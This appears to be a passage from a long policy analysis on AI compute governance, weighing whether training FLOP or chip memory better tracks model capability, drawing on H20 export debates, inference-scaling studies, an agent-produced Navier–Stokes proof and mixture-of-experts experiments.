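An outsider can also infer little about how much training a model received from the size of its training state. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as many tokens, the training FLOP would have doubled and the state would still have been 10.7 terabytes. Training a dense model with 37 billion parameters on the same tokens as V3 would take the same FLOP, but the state would be only 0.6 terabytes.

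### Leicht's argument about the H20

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, the policy writer Anton Leicht applies the same distinction to US–China policy. Leicht wrote the piece after the Trump administration cleared the H20 for sale. It sets out the best argument for that decision, but Leicht remains undecided about it.

On this account, US export controls had aimed since 2022 to stop China from building frontier AI, but not from using AI in its economy. The H20 is "a chip for deployment, not development", so banning it would extend the controls to China's economic growth. China's plans depend on putting AI into businesses nationwide. China might respond to a ban with sabotage, a state-run AI project or new limits on exports of rare materials, and the US would be taking that risk while it was ahead.

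Leicht concedes that the technical distinction between training and running models is less clear than it was. Models do better with more computing power when they run, and reinforcement learning can use H20s to improve an existing model. But Leicht says that a country that could import only H20s would lack the chips to build a competitive frontier model.

This is a reasonable description of a single H20, but a large enough order can make up for the chip's low speed. About 67,000 H20s have the arithmetic speed of 10,000 H200s. They would cost around $820 million at the reported price, and they amount to roughly 5% of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by April 2025. The buyer would also have to power and connect nearly seven times as many chips as with H200s. So the H20 makes frontier training more expensive and awkward, but a rich enough buyer could still do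 it.

Leicht also addresses a less direct objection, the "total compute" view. If Chinese companies use H20s to serve their users, they can move better chips, including smuggled ones, from serving to training. The size of this effect depends on the model. For long reasoning with a dense 70-billion-parameter model, an H20 does the work of about 1.2 H100s, so 10,000 H20s would free about 12,000 H100s. In 90 days, those H100s could perform 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, eight times what the H20s could. With DeepSeek's models, LMSYS's measurements suggest that the same H20s would free only about 2,500 H100s, which could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same period.

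Both numbers assume that China has enough H100s tied up in serving users. If it does, memory bought for deployment also increases the arithmetic capacity available for development. Leicht replies on political grounds that limiting China's total computing power would look like an attempt to limit its economy, whatever the technical reason. Leicht may be right about how China would react, but this doesn't answer the technical objection. Although memory and training FLOP measure different things, a country with more of one can often get more of the other.

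### What the thresholds leave out

*Beyond Training*, the September 2026 taxonomy that found no duties based on inference (running a model) in existing threshold rules, treats the omission as a serious gap. In its example, an ability takes 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers directly, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The second model would fall below every legal threshold in the table. The factor of 100 is illustrative rather than measured, but if extra inference can replace even a factor of 10 in training FLOP, two models with the same training FLOP can differ greatly in what they can do.

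Total inference compute across all users can exceed a model's training FLOP by orders of magnitude, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. In February 2025, DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens a day. By the 2N rule, that took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP a day, enough to match V3's training run in about nine months. This total mostly reflects how popular the service was, so a measure of capability can leave it out.

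The other kind is the amount of thinking a model does on one problem, and here the objection succeeds, because training FLOP doesn't include that thinking. Switching to memory wouldn't fix this, because the same memory can be reused for many reasoning traces. An eight-H200 server with its memory full produces about 34 tokens per second for each trace, so a 30,000-token trace takes about 15 minutes and needs 2.1 gigabytes by the end. In a day, the same 2.1 gigabytes can serve about a hundred such traces, either for a hundred different users or as a hundred attempts at one problem. Counting the tokens or FLOP a system uses on each problem would be a better way to correct training FLOP for extra thinking.

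*Beyond Training* calls the thresholds necessary but not sufficient. This is close to Heim and Koessler's position that training FLOP should be used only to decide which models get a closer look.

### How loosely memory tracks deployment

The claim that memory tracks deployment also has problems. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, compares the company's Blackwell Ultra chips with its newer Vera Rubin platform. Memory capacity per chip rose by about 3%, while the output of AI agents per dollar rose by up to 30 times.

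This is a vendor's figure and the most favorable one available, the best case on one benchmark, SemiAnalysis' AgentX. It measures output per dollar, so it depends on prices as well as speed. The gain for a typical operator could be far smaller. But even a threefold gain would be much larger than 3%, so counting only gigabytes would miss most of the growth in what operators could serve.

Familiar ways to get more from the same memory include storing weights in 4 bits, spreading a model over 72 chips and moving idle caches to cheaper storage. Bandwidth also matters because, as Elmeleegy points out, extra capacity is no use if the chip can't read it in time.

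Bandwidth limits how much of a chip's memory can serve active users. If the chip has to read everything in its memory to produce one token for each user, the time per token is the capacity in use divided by the bandwidth. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second. At 20 tokens per second for each user, it has 50 milliseconds per token, enough to read 240 gigabytes, so all 141 gigabytes of its memory are useful. At 50 tokens per second, it has 20 milliseconds and can read only 96 gigabytes. The other 45 can hold the caches of paused conversations, but not those of users who are waiting for text.

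As caches shrink, arithmetic can replace memory as the limit on deployment. If V3 had a cache as compact as V4.1-Flash's, about 17,000 traces of 30,000 tokens would fit on an eight-H200 server. Reading the full memory would still take 29 milliseconds per step, but the arithmetic for 17,000 tokens, one per trace, would take about 80 milliseconds at the chips' peak 8-bit speed, even without counting attention. Adding memory would therefore not increase total output. A server with eight H20s would also be limited by arithmetic and would produce only about 15% as many tokens as the H200 server, the same ratio as for training.

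## How far does longer thinking replace training?

If a developer could train a model with a tenth of the FLOP and recover the lost ability by letting it think longer, training FLOP would understate what the model can do, and the memory that holds its thinking might capture the difference. But if extra thinking soon stops helping, more memory mostly lets the developer serve more users. Whether memory is the better measure therefore depends on how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training, and on when more inference stops helping.

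### Ord's argument

Much of this debate starts from an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord drew on studies, mostly from before reasoning models, which found that ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. That suggests a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

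$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of training FLOP} + 0.7 \times \text{extra orders of inference}$$

Under the rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the exponent rises by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Its training compute would be well below the EU's threshold, but it would be as capable as a model above California's.

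Ord expects people to use longer thinking first on a few important problems, because the cost depends on how often they use it. A model could write trillions of tokens on a single question before the cost approached that of training. For a service that already uses most of its computing power to serve users, doubling the thinking on every question would nearly double the total. Ord thinks adding inference to the legal thresholds would be awkward, because a rule would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself.

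Ord also names the argument's main weakness, which is that many ways of using extra inference reach a plateau. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference might therefore waste most of it. Ord thought developers were quickly increasing how much inference a model could use before reaching a plateau, and cited OpenAI's o3, which had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini.

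In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1 as a case where longer thinking has already replaced training, because it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training FLOP. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both models reason at length and OpenAI has not published o1's training FLOP. DeepSeek may simply have trained its model more efficiently.

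### Ruiloba Portilla's measurements

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument on public data, as part of a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed treaty relies on training thresholds. The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under standard conditions, and the training FLOP figures come from Epoch AI. The main analysis covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. The method has four steps:

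1. Sort the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote.
2. Average the ten highest scores in each band.
3. Repeat this separately for models with different amounts of training FLOP.
4. For GPQA, read off how many tokens each group needs to score 70%.

On all four benchmarks, scores rise with more tokens and then flatten. At any given number of tokens, models with more training FLOP score higher, and so do newer models. On most of the benchmarks, newer models can also use more tokens before their scores peak. But scores still flatten for models released in every half-year, and the gain per token shows no steady trend.

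On GPQA, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, and those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for each tenfold reduction in training compute, or 25 times as many tokens. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders. Both ratios are within the one to two orders that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023.

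An exchange rate of 1.4 is also about the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7, so the two agree on how much extra thinking replaces a given amount of training. They disagree about how far this replacement can go. Ord's example works only if four orders of magnitude of extra inference count in full, while Ruiloba Portilla finds that the gains stop at a point that depends on the model's training. On that evidence, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could catch up with a 10²⁵ model on some tests but would not get close to a 10²⁷ model.

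The same study compares two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 21 billion | 117 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Training FLOP (estimated) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra thinking depended on the test. On SciCode, which tests programming for scientific problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates technical support. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the benchmarks' difficulty explains the pattern, since the larger model tended to gain more on the harder ones.

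If so, thinking replaces training best on easy tasks. On hard tasks, it helps models with more training the most, which widens the gap between them and models with less. Ruiloba Portilla writes at one point in the conclusion that the substitution works best on harder tasks, but the gpt-oss results suggest the opposite. Those results are weak evidence, because each model ran at only two levels of reasoning effort, so each rate of gain comes from two points. The larger model also stores 5.6 times as many parameters, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of training FLOP from the effect of size.

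### Problems with the exchange rate

Each point on Ruiloba Portilla's curves averages different models, so a curve that flattens does not show that any one model stops benefiting from longer thinking. The models that write the most tokens may simply be inefficient or struggling. Group sizes also vary, so the "top ten" runs are a select few in a group of hundreds but include every run in a group of six. Ruiloba Portilla calls the shortage of data the study's dominant limitation.

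Training FLOP is an estimate for most closed models. Epoch AI works out some of these estimates from benchmark scores, and Ruiloba Portilla does not mention excluding them when describing the method. Including them would make the link between training FLOP and scores partly circular.

The benchmarks are public and mostly scientific, and some flattening is inevitable because scores can't exceed 100%. A GPQA score of 70% is also low by current standards. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. A lightly trained model can reach 70% by thinking longer, but this doesn't show whether it could reach 96% with any number of tokens.

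The GPQA token counts seem to cover the whole test, which has 198 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If each model took it once, the more heavily trained models wrote about 560 tokens per question and the others about 8,100. A chatbot might write 560 tokens without extended thinking, while 8,100 looks like a reasoning trace. So the comparison is probably between larger chatbots and smaller reasoning models, in which case the reinforcement learning that taught the smaller models to reason closed part of the gap.

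Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, which also overstates the arithmetic that longer thinking requires, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. Ord describes the usual recipe, in which a developer who cuts training FLOP tenfold makes the model about a third of the size. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only four or five times as much arithmetic.

The study also leaves out repeated attempts. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a single attempt usually reaches a plateau, but many shorter independent attempts can match the gains of a longer attempt that keeps improving.

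### Larger budgets on longer tasks

Exam questions leave little room for very long thinking. A better test is to give one model a long task and raise its token budget step by step. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also used results from two cybersecurity tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

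Scores on research mathematics, computer terminal tasks and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well past the usual token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

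These gains take more and more tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so going from 50 million tokens to 100 million helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same logarithmic pattern theoretically.

Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. This fits the gpt-oss result on SciCode that better models gain more from thinking, although newer models differ from older ones in more than their training FLOP.

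Some of this improvement comes from giving models enough tokens to finish larger tasks, not from replacing training with thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on a given task from doing larger tasks, which take more work for anyone. AISI found that a task a person finishes in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Many of those tokens presumably went on carrying out the steps, which a better-trained model would also have to do. A test that stops the model early understates an ability that came from training.

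The AISI setup helped the model by notifying it when it had succeeded, in half of the main runs and all the cybersecurity ones. In the main runs, the model could also submit up to 999 answers. Outside a test, a model can get such feedback only where a computer can check the answer.

It is also unclear whether one long attempt beats several short ones. In *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up AI software, one long run beat the best of several short runs with the same total GPU-hours in nine of 12 comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Claude did better with short runs on three of them. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents working on open-ended problems improved quickly at first but eventually fell behind repeated independent attempts, while human contestants improved at an increasing rate. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes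 the same pattern in coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports far more inference than any of these tests used. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working together proved that this can happen, finishing 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. Converting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

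That is an unusually large amount of thinking about one problem, but it took little computation compared with training. By the 6ND and 2N rules, a model of any size trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 0.3% as much arithmetic to write 130 billion tokens as it needed for training. This estimate leaves out the text the agents read. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

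If Ord's rule applied to teams, ten thousand agents, four orders of magnitude more than one, would perform like a single agent with over 600 times the training FLOP. But OpenAI changed the model as well as the scale, so the result can't be credited to the number of agents alone. It used a new internal model that it calls "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and says a jump in that model's performance was one reason it tried the problem. Partway through, it switched to a version with further training.

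A smaller result from the same week helps to separate the effect of longer thinking from that of training. Nearly 100 agents settled a related open question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. The new model could therefore solve a major open problem with less than 1% of the agent-hours. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

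OpenAI's staff also helped by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moving agents from other problems, and using the company's coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The approach built on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also relied on that work, had a computer-checked proof for a version of the Euler problem by August 22, with help from several AI models.

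To tell how much the better model and the larger team each contributed, someone would have to run 10,000 agents on GPT-6 Astra, or 100 on the new model, and see whether they solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reports neither test. The Euler result suggests that the better model mattered more, and that the larger team mainly made the search faster and wider. But 100 agents might never have found the proof.

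### From thinking to memory

Longer thinking can replace some training, perhaps a tenfold increase in training compute on some tests, and it helps more on long tasks where the model can check its work. This supports using memory to measure capability only if longer thinking takes more memory, which it often doesn't.

McFadyen and colleagues let their models use up to 30 million tokens per attempt, but whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. On DeepSeek-V3, a cache for 130,000 tokens takes up 9.1 gigabytes, and an attempt of 30 million tokens would need no more than that at any moment, the same as an attempt of 1 million. The models they tested are closed and may have larger or smaller caches, but their extra ability at large budgets still came from using the same memory for longer within each attempt.

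In the GPQA example, a reasoning trace of 8,100 tokens would take about 0.6 gigabytes on V3, and one of 560 tokens about 0.04. The extra thinking that made up for a tenfold gap in training FLOP would need about half a gigabyte, compared with 671 gigabytes for the weights. Developers can reduce this further. *LightThinker++* (2026) trains models to compress their earlier reasoning as they go, which greatly lowers the peak number of tokens they hold. Its scores stopped rising at a budget of around 32,000 to 48,000 tokens, a limit the paper attributes to the model's own reasoning ability.

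Memory becomes important when many lines of thought have to run at once. If agents write T tokens in total over t seconds, at s tokens per second each, the number running at once is T/(ts). Multiplying by the average length of an agent's history, c, and the bytes of cache per token, b, gives the memory for their caches:

$$M = \frac{T}{t\,s} \times c \times b$$

In the formula, only T measures the amount of thinking. If each agent produces about 41 tokens per second, generating 130 billion tokens in 88 hours takes about 10,000 agents, which matches the number OpenAI reports. OpenAI doesn't publish its model's cache size, so the table uses three open-weight models. It assumes that each agent has a history of 100,000 tokens, and it leaves out the weights.

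| Agents at once | Time to write 130 billion tokens | Cache, Llama 3.1 405B | Cache, DeepSeek-V3 | Cache, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 516 TB | 70 TB | 0.9 TB |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 52 TB | 7 TB | 0.09 TB |
| 100 | about a year | 5 TB | 0.7 TB | 0.009 TB |

The amount of text is the same in every cell, but the memory varies by a factor of nearly 60,000. A factor of 100 comes from how long the operator is willing to wait, and the rest comes from the design of the model's attention. These models probably couldn't have found the proof, however much memory they had.

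Waiting a year instead of four days matters in a race between companies or countries. The best argument for counting memory here is that it measures how fast an operator can get through a given amount of thinking. But speed doesn't rise in proportion to memory. In NVIDIA's data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight H200s, doubling the number of simultaneous conversations from 128 to 256 raised total tokens processed per second by only 25%, so the same job would finish 20% sooner with twice the cache.

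Operators can also use more memory to give users faster replies. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports that an NVIDIA B200 running V4-Pro produced 255 tokens per second when each user received 75, so each chip served only three or four users. Each chip has 180 gigabytes, so it produced about 1.4 tokens per second per gigabyte. The slower H20s in LMSYS's setup, which was tuned for total output, produced about 6 tokens per second per gigabyte with the same model. The two tests weren't matched, so the fourfold difference is rough.

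With a fixed stock of chips, an operator that spends more inference on each task can serve fewer people. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. An operator with 70 terabytes of memory free for V3's caches could put 10,000 agents on one problem or give 10,000 customers an agent each, and would use the same amount of memory either way.

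## Does capability follow stored parameters or arithmetic?

Long reasoning often needs little extra memory, so if memory does track capability, it is probably because of the memory that holds the weights. Mixture-of-experts models can show whether stored parameters or arithmetic makes a larger model better, because the two can vary separately, whereas in dense models they rise together.

### Holding arithmetic fixed

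The 6ND rule estimates training FLOP from active parameters and training tokens, so adding experts while holding both constant raises the total parameter count without changing training FLOP. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) uses this design. Every model uses about 1.5 billion parameters per token and trains on about 57 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The number of experts per layer rises from 32 to 1,008. Based on the size of one expert, this increases the total from 2.3 billion parameters to about 51 billion. Any difference in results between the smallest and largest models comes from the extra experts.

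A looser design fixes only the FLOP budget and lets the experimenter trade active parameters against training tokens. This is closer to how developers plan a model, but the results are harder to interpret. The best sparse models, which use a small share of their parameters on each token, tend to have fewer active parameters and train on more text, so part of their advantage comes from the extra text.

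### More storage lowers the loss

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used the looser design. At every training budget tested, loss fell as models became sparser. The best sparse models had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and more training text than the best dense models.

The pattern changed when the total parameter count was also fixed. Making a small model sparser eventually hurt its performance, because a small model that leaves nearly all its parameters idle does very little arithmetic per token. The best sparsity rose with the model's total size and fell as the training budget grew.

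Idle parameters still add less capability than parameters the model uses. In a small-scale test in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model performed better than a dense model with the same arithmetic per token, but worse than a dense model with the same total parameters, which did about 93 times as much arithmetic. This result fits the earlier assumption that DeepSeek-V3's ability lies between that of its two hypothetical dense counterparts.

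At Amazon, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained expert models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 79 billion in total, then fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L = \frac{k_1}{P^{p}} + \frac{k_2}{D^{q}} + \frac{k_3}{u^{r}} + \frac{k_4}{P^{v}\,G^{w}\,u^{x}} + L_0$$

P is the total parameter count, D the number of training tokens, u the share of parameters used on each token, and G a measure of how finely the developer divides the experts. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as P grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. The next two grow as u falls, so they penalize leaving parameters unused.

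For a model with 1 billion active parameters, 100 billion training tokens and a G of 4, the formula predicts that raising total parameters from 2 billion to 20 billion lowers the loss from 1.88 to 1.77. Getting the same reduction from more text would take about 3.9 times as many tokens. So in this case, ten times the storage lowers the loss roughly as much as four times the training FLOP, or somewhat less than four times if the developer uses the extra FLOP for a larger model as well as more text. Measuring capability by training FLOP would leave out the gain from added storage, and measuring it by total parameters would overstate that gain.

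Sarkar and colleagues found that greater sparsity kept lowering the loss for a given FLOP budget across the range they tested, which went up to about 98% of parameters idle. Hardware limited the benefit, because on 512 GPUs the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per training FLOP as the least sparse. When they fixed the cluster and the training time instead of the FLOP budget, a less sparse model did better.

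According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Moonshot reported gains for Kimi K2 from increasing sparsity, which means adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. K2 stores 1.04 trillion parameters and uses eight of 384 routed experts per layer. The reported gains support adding experts at that scale, but they come from a scaling law, which developers fit on smaller models.

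### Equal memory and equal FLOP

Two models with the same total parameters and training FLOP can differ in quality. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters. In one test, they compared a dense model with mixture-of-experts models that had two or four experts per layer, all with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training budget.

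The mixture-of-experts models reached a lower loss than the dense model, even though they used fewer parameters on each token. They needed 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token, so with the same total arithmetic they trained on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as much text. The extra text more than made up for having fewer active parameters.

The best number of experts depends on both training FLOP and memory. With 10²² training FLOP, their formula gives four experts for a 24-gigabyte chip and 16 for an 80-gigabyte one. With 10²⁴, it gives a dense model for either chip and 16 experts for a server with 640 gigabytes. A developer with plenty of FLOP and little memory does best with a dense model, which uses every stored parameter for each token.

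### Knowledge and reasoning

Loss averages over all kinds of text, so a lower loss doesn't mean every ability has improved. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained dense and expert models on 65 billion tokens. On questions about world knowledge, the expert models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters while using far fewer per token. On mathematics and commonsense questions, they did worse than those dense models.

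Toy tasks gave the same result. Mixture-of-experts models again matched dense models of equal total size at memorizing a phone book. Adding experts didn't help with finding the shortest path through a network, but making a dense model wider did.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved a version of this for models with one layer. In the proof, a model must decide whether two points in a network share a neighbor. Attention must pass along information about both points' links in a list of numbers, and the experts work only on that list. If the list is too short to hold the information, no number of experts can recover it. Memorizing is easier to divide up, because the router can send each expert a share of the entries to store. Real models have dozens of layers, so we can't infer much from the proof about how well a large model will reason, but it explains why experts might help with memorizing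 more than reasoning.

*MoRE* (2026) describes a new expert layer that stores more parameters for the same active FLOP. Models with this layer memorized more phone-book entries than ordinary mixture-of-experts models.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of the split in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active. As they added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, training loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, kept rising. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell.

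This reversal appeared mainly in models with more active parameters, where denser models did better on mathematics and two programming tests. Among models with few active parameters, sparser ones still did better at mathematics.

Reasoning scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per stored parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. A likely reason is that adding experts leaves each one with less text to learn from. The average expert trains on about 31 billion tokens when two of eight experts are active, but on about 1 billion when two of 256 are. One billion tokens may be enough to store facts but too few to learn a general method. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, models that used more experts per token reasoned better, so arithmetic per token also mattered.

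Nakamura and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning on mathematics problems or, separately, taking the majority answer from 128 attempts would remove the pattern. Both raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse on GSM8K.

Some of the drop in programming scores could come from repeated training data. That experiment's training set repeated its Python code four times, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. The paper's largest models each have about 1 billion active parameters and 20 billion training tokens, but the dense model stores 1 billion parameters and the mixture-of-experts model stores 8.5 billion. The main mathematics experiment used a different training set.

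Researchers also disagree about which tests measure reasoning. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Jelassi and colleagues count it as commonsense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues group it with memorization. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with equal loss did about equally well on commonsense questions and world knowledge, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension.

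### Adding arithmetic without adding parameters

The opposite experiment keeps the stored parameters fixed and adds arithmetic. A looped model does this by running the same middle layers several times for each token. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, Meta, 2026) compared a looped expert model that stored 1.3 billion parameters with an ordinary one that stored 2.9 billion. Each took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train.

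| Test | Ordinary model, 2.9 billion | Looped model, one pass | Looped model, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 29.8 | 18.6 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.9 | 29.2 | 42.2 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 13.8 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 39.8 | 18.2 | 27.1 |

With four passes, the looped model roughly matched the larger one on both reasoning tests. Going from one pass to four closed 96% of the gap on GSM8K but only 41% on TriviaQA. Comparing against one pass overstates the gain somewhat, because the model was trained with several passes.

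Part of the factual gap comes from training data rather than storage. Looping uses up FLOP, so the smaller model trained on only about 3 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for the larger one, and had fewer chances to learn each fact.

The same study also has evidence against a strict split. Among models trained with 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, mixture-of-experts models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters, both on reasoning and overall, when they had at least eight times as many experts as they used per token. Adding experts improved their reasoning.

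The amount of training text probably explains the difference from Nakamura and colleagues' result. At that budget, a model with 0.3 billion active parameters trains on about 280 billion tokens. If it stores 1.3 billion parameters, that is over 200 tokens per stored parameter, ten times the ratio at which Nakamura and colleagues' models reasoned best. Extra parameters can help with everything when text is that plentiful, but they mostly help with facts when it is scarce.

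Some released models may also store more parameters than certain tasks require. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) reports that leaving out some of the experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss models did not worsen their results on reasoning benchmarks. Several of those benchmarks test common sense, so the result may not hold for hard mathematics.

Across the controlled experiments, weight memory predicted what a model knows better than how well it solves problems. But those models had only a few billion parameters, and frontier models store hundreds of times as many. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 22 tokens per stored parameter and Kimi K2 on about 15, close to the ratio where reasoning peaked in Nakamura and colleagues' models. If reasoning peaks at the same ratio in larger models, Kimi K3 would need about 56 trillion training tokens to make full use of its 2.8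 trillion parameters for reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues expect that larger training sets could favor sparser models.

### Pairs of released models

Another test is to compare two released models, one with more total parameters and the other trained with more FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are a clear example. Both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama used almost ten times as much arithmetic on each token, while V3 stores two-thirds more parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two models before fine-tuning, V3 scored higher on mathematics and code and about the same on trivia.

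Total parameters rank the models correctly here, while training FLOP does not. But if V3 led because of its extra storage, its lead should have been largest on trivia. V3 came out five months later, and better training data or methods would more easily explain its lead in mathematics and code.

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested the knowledge of 12 recent models with 321 questions from Japanese accounting, tax and banking exams. The exams took place in 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the models had no web access in the main test. Most mistakes came from missing knowledge, and few from faulty calculation.

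Across the nine open-weight models, scores had a correlation of 0.82 with total parameters. We would expect this if stored parameters hold knowledge, but with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.96. Larger models also tend to get more training FLOP, and the study doesn't compare scores with FLOP, so it can't show which of the two matters more.

Individual models can be far from the trend, as these four show.

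| Model | Total parameters | Score | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 79.9% | 16,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | about half a trillion | 73.1% | 23,500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 59.1% | 14,200 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 58.2% | 29,000 |

V4.1-Flash beat Mistral Large 4 by 15 points with about half the parameters, and it wrote less text per question, so longer thinking doesn't explain the lead. Its weights and cache both need less memory than Large 4's at equal precision. Ranking the two models by memory would therefore put them in the wrong order, even on a test where memory should predict scores well.

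A comparison on practical tasks also gives evidence against total parameters as a measure of capability. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and tests it against four open-weight models with 428 to 975 billion total parameters. Three of the four also use about twice as many parameters per token. The smaller model came first among the five on two benchmarks, including one on using software tools, and second on eight more. The developers ran these tests themselves, and without training token counts, the results don't show whether training FLOP would have ranked the models better.

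Kimi K3's ranking can change with the task. At release, it was second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of agents doing knowledge work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). On JFinBench, K3 was 16 points behind Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't publish Fable 5's size, so the gap could come from Fable 5 having more parameters, more Japanese financial text in its training, or both.

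### What else differs between released models

Training data is the hardest difference to rule out. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers have nearly caught up in the areas they prioritize, such as coding agents, but not in specialized ones such as Japanese finance. A developer that added more Japanese tax law to its training text could raise its model's JFinBench score without changing the model's size and with little or no change in training FLOP.

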